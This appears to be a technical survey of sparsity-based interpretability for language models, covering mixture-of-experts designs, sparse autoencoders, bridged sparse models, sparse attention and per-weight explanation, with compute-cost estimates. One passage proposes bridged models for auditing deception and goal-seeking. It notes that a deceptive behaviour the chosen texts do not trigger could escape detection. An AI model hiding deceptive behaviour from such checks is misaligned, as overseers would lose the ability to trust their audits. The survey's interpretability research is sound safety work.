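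Comparing the best expert with a dense layer also favours MoEs. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so an average expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, of which about 156 are used for testing. The highest of 64 scores from such small samples tends to be too high, whereas a dense layer gets a single score from 1,250 test tokens.

A neuron that detects one concept may also respond to others. The probe shows this only if those other concepts are common among the negative examples. The probe is therefore a better test of whether a neuron detects a given concept than of whether it responds only to that concept.

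### A controlled comparison on chess

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares dense models and MoEs on the same data, with the same number of active parameters. The models have eight layers and predict the next character in records of chess games. Because the position of every piece is known, researchers can check neurons against 768 facts about the board (whether each of 12 kinds of piece is on each of 64 squares).

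The coverage score takes the neuron that best predicts each fact and averages these neurons' F1 scores. The reconstruction score uses only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact, and measures how well these neurons together reproduce the whole board.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
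| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE, with eight experts of which two are active, did better than the dense model on both scores at almost the same loss. It also has four times as many neurons per layer, which makes it easier to find one that indicates each fact well. Even so, a coverage of 0.424 means that no single neuron reliably indicates a typical fact.

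### Do the findings on polysemantic experts conflict?

Korznikov and colleagues cite *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that the active units in MoEs remain polysemantic. But Guo and colleagues' observations are about experts rather than neurons. They found that different experts process overlapping sets of tokens and become similar to each other. Experts could process the same tokens and still have monosemantic neurons, or process entirely separate tokens and have polysemantic ones.

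These findings are compatible. Herbst and colleagues claim that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, but accept that some superposition probably remains. Guo and colleagues show that experts can fail to specialize.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) use the terms in a third way in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then recover them. They use "more monosemantic" to mean that features interfere less, even if no feature has a neuron to itself. For example, if two neurons store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), the features don't interfere, even though each neuron responds to both.

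The MoE versions divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They stored fewer features per number than the dense network, and fewer still as the number of experts rose. Part of that trend may come from the formula, which divides the score by the number of active experts (1, 2 and 5 in the three MoEs). That division can't explain the difference between the dense network and the four-expert MoE, since both scores are divided by 1.

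In this experiment, the dense network had a lower loss than the MoEs at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that sparsity may improve interpretability without sacrificing performance. The dense network and the MoEs had the same number of total parameters, so the MoEs used only a fifth to a quarter of their capacity on each input. In smaller networks with equal active parameters, adding experts lowered the loss, as it does in language models.

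### Topics, tokens or tasks?

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad topics, such as biology, or in particular tokens and grammatical patterns. Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts do narrow tasks. To label an expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview these passages and the tokens the expert made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts in the same layer were active.

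Most experts scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran.

These labels can't describe everything the experts do. An average expert in Qwen3 processes about 6% of all tokens, and far less than 6% of ordinary text is about Iranian counties. Even if the expert with that label is used much less than average, it must also process many tokens about other things. A label based on the largest contributions leaves those tokens out, much as the early tests of SoLU missed information in weak activations.

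Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote 20 sentences in which the expert should act on one word and promote another. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the promoted word in its layer, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This control is weak evidence, because the router leaves an average OLMoE expert out 87.5% of the time.

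For a measure that doesn't depend on labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the tokens each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed most from the average when the clusters were finest, which they take as evidence that experts have narrow tasks. But merging clusters can never increase the divergence, so the finest division should nearly always score highest. The sharp rise in the scores towards the last layers is more informative.

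Further evidence suggests that experts don't specialize in broad topics. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found no OLMoE expert that the router used at least twice as much for one of 14 academic subjects as for any other.

### How MoE-X makes experts sparse

MoE-X, designed by Yang and colleagues, changes both the experts and the router. An ordinary expert uses GELU, a smooth activation function that almost never outputs exactly zero. In the chess models, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two active experts had nonzero outputs. Replacing GELU with ReLU reduced that number to about 166 in the full design.

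The router then sends each token to the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a bell curve, and calculates the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the token and from summary statistics of the expert's weights. The expected number of active neurons is

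D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With 2,048 neurons and μ/σ = −1, about 325 should be active. With μ/σ = −2, the estimate falls to 47, so the router prefers that expert. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this calculation, which makes the chosen experts sparser still. With ReLU experts, the new router reduced the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

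Most of the improvement in interpretability comes from ReLU. It raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the router brought it to 0.840. Coverage hardly changed. ReLU alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since a dense ReLU model scored slightly below the dense GELU model on both measures.

### What MoE-X costs to train

Yang and colleagues initialized the chess version of MoE-X by training a dense model and copying its MLP weights into the experts, a technique called upcycling. When they instead trained MoE-X from random weights, its reconstruction score was 0.657, below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer, though its coverage was higher, at 0.398 compared with 0.377. Their explanation for the lower score is that each expert receives only a quarter of the tokens, and that neurons continue to become more interpretable after the loss has levelled off.

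The compute used for upcycling therefore has to be counted too. The MoE stage takes about as much compute per token as the dense baseline, because the active parameters match. The dense model that supplies the weights has an MLP half as wide as the baseline's, so it takes about 0.6 times as much compute per token. If both stages were equally long, MoE-X would need 1.6 times the baseline's compute for a slightly lower loss. The real figure is unclear, partly because the paper gives the length of training as 60,000 steps in one place and 600,000 in another.

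The language experiments allow a better estimate. Yang and colleagues trained all the models on about 33 billion tokens of web text. The small MoEs use 180 million active parameters, while the small dense model has 124 million. They also trained a dense model with 354 million, so one can interpolate between the two dense models to estimate the size that would match each MoE's perplexity. Perplexity, the measure in the table, is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

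| Test text | Dense, 124M | Dense, 354M | Ordinary MoE | MoE-X | Multiplier, ordinary MoE | Multiplier, MoE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 22.83 | 17.19 | 18.36 | 19.42 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| LAMBADA | 32.71 | 24.31 | 27.63 | 28.11 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 37.87 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 35.70 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

On OpenWebText, for example, a dense model would need about 225 million parameters to match MoE-X, which uses 180 million, so the multiplier is 0.80. These figures are rough because only two dense models define the curve. If the language version also began with a dense training run of the same length, its multiplier range would rise from 0.8–1.2 to about 1.3–2.0.

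Among small models, MoE-X did worse than the ordinary MoE on three of the four texts. Among medium-sized models, each design did better on two. The loss in performance from making an MoE more interpretable in this way therefore seems small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Yang and colleagues measured interpretability on text by scoring 1,000 random neurons with the kind of automated test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and applied the descriptions. The test passages covered all levels of activation, so information hidden in weak activations would lower the score. Small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the small dense model, and medium MoE-X scored higher.

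### How Monet reaches 262,144 experts

Park and colleagues gave their design, Monet, 262,144 experts in every layer, hoping that each could specialise in one concept. Storing that many separate experts takes a lot of memory. In PEER, a million experts would need 4.3 billion weights per layer with a residual stream of 2,048 channels, even though each expert is a single neuron.

Monet instead builds each expert from two halves. In the horizontal version, the bottom half reads from the residual stream and the top half writes back to it. Any bottom half can pair with any top half, so 512 of each can form 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The router scores the bottom and top halves separately, and an expert's score is the product of its halves' scores. The vertical version divides each expert into left and right halves.

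The layer can learn fewer separate things than it has experts. In the horizontal version, experts that share a bottom half detect the same patterns in the residual stream and differ only in what they write to it.

Monet also doesn't save compute the way MoE models usually do, because to run efficiently on GPUs it computes all the halves for every token and multiplies the results of the unselected ones by zero. Its compute therefore depends on its total parameters, and Park and colleagues compare it with dense Llama models of similar total size. All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with zero and with five examples in the prompt.

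| Parameters, dense / Monet | No examples: dense | No examples: Monet (vertical) | Five examples: dense | Five examples: Monet (vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet is slightly larger and slightly less accurate than the dense model at every size. A proper compute multiplier would require the models' losses, but accuracy is a rough substitute. Interpolating between the dense models' accuracies suggests that the two larger vertical models need 1.25 to 1.6 times as much compute as equally accurate dense models, and the horizontal version about twice as much. An error of one percentage point in the average accuracies would change these figures by about a third.

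### Are Monet's experts monosemantic?

Park and colleagues' evidence is mainly examples and deletion tests. One expert responds to the names of US states. Another responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and a third to "Bay" in "Bayesian", so the experts respond to more than a token's spelling.

In a version trained on code, deleting the experts associated with Python reduced the share of Python problems that the model solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. The average drop for five other programming languages was 1.1 points. Deleting the JavaScript experts had a less selective effect, with a drop of 9.1 points for JavaScript and an average of 1.4 points for the other languages. In a 1.4-billion-parameter text model, deleting the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of continuing a toxic prompt with toxic text from 93% to 77%, without lowering average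 accuracy.

These tests show that Monet stores some knowledge in separable groups of experts, but not that each expert has a single meaning. A group can specialise in Python even if its individual experts are hard to interpret.

Results were less favourable in the chess experiments of Yang and colleagues, where both versions of Monet scored below the dense model, with coverage of 0.312 and 0.283 and reconstruction scores of 0.528 and 0.482. PEER also scored below it, with coverage of 0.323 and a reconstruction score of 0.426. Having very many small experts is therefore not enough to produce interpretable neurons. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts cannot work independently because both designs select an expert by combining two scores.

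Both groups could be right, because Yang and colleagues examined individual activations in chess models, while Park and colleagues mostly examined when the router uses whole experts on text and code.

### Why load balancing works against specialisation

Load balancing, which gives every expert a similar number of tokens, may limit how far experts specialise. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them, and 40% of the tokens are code. If one expert specialises in code, it can receive only 25% of all tokens under perfect balance. The remaining code tokens, 15% of the total, go to experts that are learning something else.

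Guo and colleagues describe how this can reinforce itself. Experts that train on each other's tokens become more alike, so the router's choices between them become more uniform, and the experts then share even more tokens. They argue that the problem is worst in fine-tuning, where the data often come from a single field. *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026) mentions well-balanced MoEs in which the experts' outputs were up to 99% similar.

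The conflict isn't inevitable. In the example, one expert could take Python and another the remaining code. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, when each token goes to one expert, strongly specialised experts can still receive equal numbers of tokens. The proof doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement.

Balance and specialisation can develop together. Chaudhari and colleagues trained three tiny MoEs that differed only in their initial weights. The one that used a single expert had a loss of 0.08, the one that sent a small share of inputs to a second expert had a loss of 0.04, and the one that divided the inputs among all three experts had a loss of 0.025.

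Many systems calculate the balancing penalty separately on each GPU. If one GPU holds mostly code, the penalty pushes its tokens towards all the experts, even when the whole batch is already balanced. According to *Function Over Form* (2026), Qiu and others showed in 2025 that this hinders specialisation, and proposed measuring balance across all GPUs instead.

### Adding a loss for specialisation

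Guo and colleagues kept the balancing penalty and added two more terms to the training loss. One penalises similar outputs from the active experts on the same token. If two experts output (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their overlap adds 0.64 to the penalty in each direction, while outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add nothing. The other rewards variation in the routing scores, so that the router makes clearer choices.

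They report that this reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and improved results by up to 23.79% relative to an ordinary balancing loss, while the load stayed about as even as before. These results suggest that specialisation can improve quality, but they come from fine-tuning pretrained models and provide no multiplier for training from scratch. Less overlap between experts also doesn't establish that their neurons are easier to interpret.

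*Function Over Form* reports that methods that compare experts' outputs or parameters have been restricted to fine-tuning and other post-training because of their overhead. Newer methods reduce this overhead by working on the router's representations of the experts instead. *E = T*H/(O+B)* reports that, under some training conditions, penalizing similar outputs strengthens the experts that already dominate and leaves more of the others dead.

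Monet builds both goals into pretraining by adding two terms to its loss. One encourages the router to spread its scores evenly over the experts, and the other encourages it to choose confidently for each token. Monet's accuracy figures already reflect any accuracy lost because of these terms.

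## Can a dense model be explained or made sparse for less?

Explaining a finished dense model takes far less compute than training a weight-sparse model of the same capability. One large suite of sparse autoencoders took about 15% as much compute as training the main model it covers, and making the attention of a 7-billion-parameter model sparse took about 1%. But the autoencoders reproduce only part of the model's behaviour, and sparse attention leaves the neurons as they were. A third method, which couples a dense model to a weight-sparse one, could explain more but still requires training the sparse model.

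### How a sparse autoencoder explains a layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the activation pattern that belongs to one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while limiting the number of nonzero entries in f.

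An SAE can wrongly reconstruct the activations of the small network that stores three colours in two neurons. Suppose the SAE has one feature per colour and tests for each colour as the network does. When only red is present, it reconstructs the activations exactly. But when red and green occur together, the tests for red and green each give only 1/2. The real activations are (1/2, √3/2), but the decoder outputs (1/4, √3/4), which has the right direction but half the size.

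A transcoder has the same structure but approximates an MLP layer's computation. Korznikov and colleagues showed, in a test on known neurons, that neither method is guaranteed to find the units the model uses.

### The price of a full suite

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models. Each layer has one SAE for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity.

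The team reports using over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. The accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding compute for the larger model whose predictions Gemma learned from. By the 6 × N × D rule, GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion tokens, took about 4.3 × 10²³, so the two figures agree, at between 6 and 7 × 10²² FLOPs.

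Most of that compute goes toward covering more of the model. An SAE with 131,072 features for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.01% of the compute used to train Gemma itself. Running Gemma on the same text to produce the activations takes about three times as much compute as training the SAE. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and reused them, because storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

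The cost grows with the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper with the same lead author as the work on weight-sparse transformers, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. For GPT-4, they fitted

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where the error is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reproduce, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. A hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute leaves an error of about 24%, and ten times as much still leaves 21%. Under this law, no amount of compute brings the error below 9%, possibly because some of the activations are unstructured noise.

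Dead features also waste compute. Up to 90% of features died in experiments without countermeasures. The team kept this to 7% in the largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead features to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

### What the reconstruction misses

Training an SAE doesn't change the dense model, so the model performs as well as before. To measure how much the SAE fails to capture, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them while the model runs, and see how much the loss rises.

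An older way to report the result is the share of loss recovered, relative to setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's predictions. The GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2%. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for instance, that score would mean a loss 0.18 nats above the original model's.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead calculate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of a model with an SAE inserted. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.07, as in the law of Sarkar and colleagues, inserting the SAE raises GPT-4's reducible loss by about 17%.

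This tenfold loss comes from a single SAE, placed five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the activations at every layer would probably cause a larger loss, because each SAE would receive activations that earlier ones had distorted.

An SAE's location also affects how much it raises the loss. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests, SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, although they left a similar share of the variance unexplained. Their explanation is that earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, while any single attention or MLP layer adds just a small part of it.

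Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor suite in December 2025, covering the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Gemma Scope 2*, with the largest rise in loss at the residual stream. They also fine-tuned some SAEs end to end, training them to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. They say it is still an open problem to measure how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

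### Following features across layers

The same feature can appear in several layers, and SAEs trained separately on those layers each learn their own copy. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting features in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This needs a decoder matrix for every such pair of layers. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The compute would grow equally fast, but sparse kernels kept its growth roughly linear. The researchers trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

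Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for the smallest GPT-2, with 24,576 features per layer. If it follows the standard design, it has about 1.7 billion weights, 14 times as many as the model it explains. A transcoder with the same proportions for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, would have about 300 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as OLMo-7B itself. Draye and colleagues call training one that large computationally prohibitive.

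Their GPT-2 transcoders had a replacement score above 80%. This score is the share of the prompt's influence on the prediction that passes through features rather than leftover error, so up to a fifth of that influence remains unexplained even in a model with 124 million parameters. Transcoders also replace only the MLP layers, so they don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, even though dozens of heads can carry the influence of one feature on another.

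### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to explain an already trained dense model by training an entire weight-sparse model alongside it, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back. The encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is just a matrix. A bridge is therefore a kind of SAE, except that its features are channels of a working sparse model, which has so few connections that one can trace how each feature is computed.

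Good translations alone would not make the two models compute alike, so training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss:

- The reconstruction term penalises errors in translating activations, in both directions.
- The dense-to-sparse term takes the dense model's activations at some layer, encodes them, runs the remaining layers of the sparse model and penalises any difference from the dense model's prediction.
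- The sparse-to-dense term starts with the sparse model's activations, decodes them, and runs the remaining layers of the dense model, with the same penalty.

Ideally, the training would cover every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers. But even a four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, which allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those that switch between the sparse and dense models once.

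The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the compute still applies to bridging, because the sparse model has to be about as capable as the dense model to reproduce its predictions. The extra terms add to that. With eight layers, calculating all the terms at every step would take the equivalent of about 4.5 additional passes through each model, and the number grows with depth. The developer can keep using the efficient dense model, though, so only the explanation requires the extra compute.

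### Two attempts to steer the dense model

If a bridge works, researchers should be able to learn how to change a concept in the dense model by changing it in the sparse model. Gao and colleagues tested this with two four-layer sparse models, each coupled to the same four-layer dense model.

The researchers picked one important channel in the sparse model and measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt. They used the bridge to convert this difference into a change to the dense model's activations, then applied that change at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

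In one experiment, the channel encoded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. The prompt contained a double-quoted string. When the team pushed the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The other experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon in Python. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the team pushed the channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe this as partially editing the dense model's representation. This may be because the dense model also stores the type of line in places that this channel doesn't capture.

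Both results suggest that the bridges translate some concepts correctly, but they are weak evidence that the models use the same circuits. The dense model could respond to the change even if it doesn't compute the concept in the same way. The team also chose the channels by hand and calls the work preliminary.

Bridging an entire frontier model is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The sparse model would then have far less to learn. They suggest that the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. But training would force the two models to agree only on the chosen texts, so a deceptive behaviour that those texts don't trigger could go unnoticed. Even a narrow behaviour may need a very large circuit in a capable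 model.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Draye and colleagues changed the dense model itself. Their method removes connections between tokens, not weights, so a connection here means that one attention head passes information from one token to another. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so some information always flows. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each connection, which is open with probability

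1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

where q is the current token's query and k the earlier token's key. If q·k is 3, the gate is open about 95% of the time, and if it is −3, about 5%. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so training can start from the dense model's weights.

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open connections. Training minimises it on the condition that the model's loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, the objective is

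expected connections + λ · (loss − τ)

and the procedure adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. When the loss is too high, λ rises and the model can recover. In the OLMo-7B run, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and this mechanism relaxed the pressure until it came down again.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
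|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

In GPT-2, the average attention head keeps fewer than ten connections across a 64-token text. Keeping the strongest connection for every token would leave many more, which is one reason Draye and colleagues let the number of connections vary.

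Making OLMo-7B's attention sparse added at most about 1% to its training compute. It took 14 days of H100 time, in which the GPU could do about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations at peak speed, while the original training on about 2.5 trillion tokens took roughly 10²³ operations. The share may be much higher for small models, since GPT-2 needed half as much GPU time despite having less than a fiftieth of the parameters.

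The rise in loss is a larger penalty than the added compute. According to the scaling laws of Sarkar and colleagues and of Ludziejewski and colleagues, a dense model could reach a loss of 2.29 with roughly 60 to 70% of the compute it needs for 2.25. Sparse attention therefore takes about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much compute as a dense model to reach the same loss. This estimate is rough because both laws come from other data. A stricter target would reduce the penalty but slow training.

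The method also worked on longer texts in a preliminary test. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with an 8,192-token context kept about 0.4% of its connections and found facts hidden in long texts as accurately as a dense version trained on the same data.

Sparse attention makes later analysis faster. Tracing how features influence each other in GPT-2 took several hours per prompt with dense attention and several minutes with sparse attention, because there is no influence to calculate through closed connections. But the MLP neurons remain dense and polysemantic, so researchers still need transcoders to interpret them.

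The sparse model's circuits also differ from the original's. On two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The overlap between individual connections was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since their aim is a model with simpler circuits. The findings therefore apply only if a developer uses the sparse version.

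### A fixed cost or a multiplier

SAEs and sparse post-training add a one-off amount of compute to dense training, whereas training a weight-sparse model from scratch multiplies the compute needed for both training and inference.

| Method | Added to training | Added to each token in use | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE suite for Gemma 2 | About 15% of the 9B model's training | Nothing, unless the SAEs run too | Unchanged |
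| Bridged sparse model | At least the cost of training the sparse model | Nothing, unless the sparse model runs too | Unchanged |
| Sparse attention in OLMo-7B | About 1% | Little | Slightly higher loss |
| Weight sparsity from scratch | 100 to 1,000 times dense training | 100 to 1,000 times dense inference | The sparse model |

Suppose a dense model takes one unit of compute to train and three to serve its users. Training a suite of SAEs with 15% of the model's training compute raises the total from 4 to 4.15 units. An equally capable weight-sparse model would take 400 to 4,000 units to train and serve.

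SAEs have to be trained again for each new model, though this can take less compute when the new model is related to an earlier one. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs they had already trained on the base models.

Using SAEs to monitor a model as it runs also adds compute for every token. For Gemma 2 9B, the encoder of one SAE with 131,072 features adds about 5%. Running one at each of the 42 layers would roughly triple the model's compute per token.

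## How much interpretability does sparsity buy?

Weight sparsity makes individual connections easier to explain, but most of them remain unexplained even in sparse models. In the closest available comparison, an automated test reliably explained 9.6% of a sparse model's nonzero weights and 1.5% of those in a dense model with the same architecture. That gap overstates the benefit if researchers have a better way to interpret dense models than examining individual weights. An October 2026 essay argues that they do, because most neurons in large dense models already have one main function.

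### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a group of weights does in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, instead examines when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

The pipeline sets one MLP weight to zero and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. It gives a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. Gemini writes short Python functions to pick out such tokens. For one weight in a code model, the function checks whether the token is "import" or "from". The pipeline tries 100 functions per weight and keeps the best.

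To score a function, the pipeline keeps the weight only at the tokens the function picks out. If the description is right, the model should recover nearly all the performance it loses without the weight. The pipeline then keeps the weight only at the other tokens, where it should make almost no difference.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 (real effects are much smaller). Keeping the weight only at the chosen tokens gives a loss of 2.001, which undoes 90% of the increase. Keeping it only at the other tokens gives 2.008, which undoes 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function may select at most half of all tokens, so one that selected tokens at random would score at most about 0.5.

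A function could still fit quirks of the text given to Gemini, so the researchers divided the text into 12 parts. They used one part to write and select the functions and another for a single check. For a stricter "robust" test, they scored each function on the remaining ten parts and required a high average that was clearly better than chance.

### A twofold gap or a sixfold one

The main comparison uses two models that Drori trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. In one model, about 98% of the weights are zero. The other has the same architecture but no sparsity constraint. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested a code model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% sparsity, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed each test.

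| Model | Text used to write the function | One check on new text | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

Between Drori's two models, sparsity roughly doubles the share of explained weights on the single check and multiplies it by about six on the robust test. The robust test is probably the better guide, because much of Pythia's result on the single check is due to chance. When the researchers changed the sample of text, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted for the sparse models, but only 47% did for Pythia.

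The percentages also don't account for the number of weights to explain. The dense model has about 5,000 nonzero weights for every 100 in Drori's sparse model. By the robust test, about 90 of those 100 weights are unexplained, compared with more than 4,900 of the 5,000 in the dense model.

The comparison doesn't match the models on loss, though. The sparse model's loss on SimpleStories is 2.98 nats per token, and the paper doesn't give the dense model's. The text used for the code model may also be a poor match for its training data, which isn't public. The researchers used other Python code, on which the model's loss is 2.34, compared with about 0.9 to 1.3 for Gao and colleagues' models on their own data. Replacing Gemini with three other language models changed the share of explained weights by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models being interpreted stayed the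 same.

A passing function describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Most functions depend on a single token, and few use more than two or three neighbouring ones. They can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some unexplained weights may still have simple roles. One weight in the circuit that closes strings scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

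Explaining a neuron's weights can reveal things that a description of the neuron leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 strongest because the others' effects were too small to measure. Some of the 20 raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or near punctuation. Not all 20 pass the test individually, but together they suggest how the neuron distinguishes speech verbs from similar verbs.

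### Small circuits can be wrong

The other main evidence for weight sparsity is that Gao and colleagues found circuits with about a sixteenth as many edges as a dense model's. In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with three tasks in simple English. In one, the model completes "when Rita [did something]," with "he" or "she". In another, two people appear and the model chooses "him" or "her" to match the first. In the third, the model decides whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

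Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense models on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The basic result held up, but Drori also found signs that the circuits do not reflect how the full models work.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have a circuit for this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. It was larger than the circuit for the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but still small enough to be mistaken for a discovery.

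Nodes also changed roles after pruning. In the full model, one node was active on male names, with a positive value, but after pruning it was active on female names, with a negative value. In the pruned model, another seemed to detect the gender of the first person mentioned and determine the pronoun accordingly, but in the full model its value at the last word didn't depend on that person.

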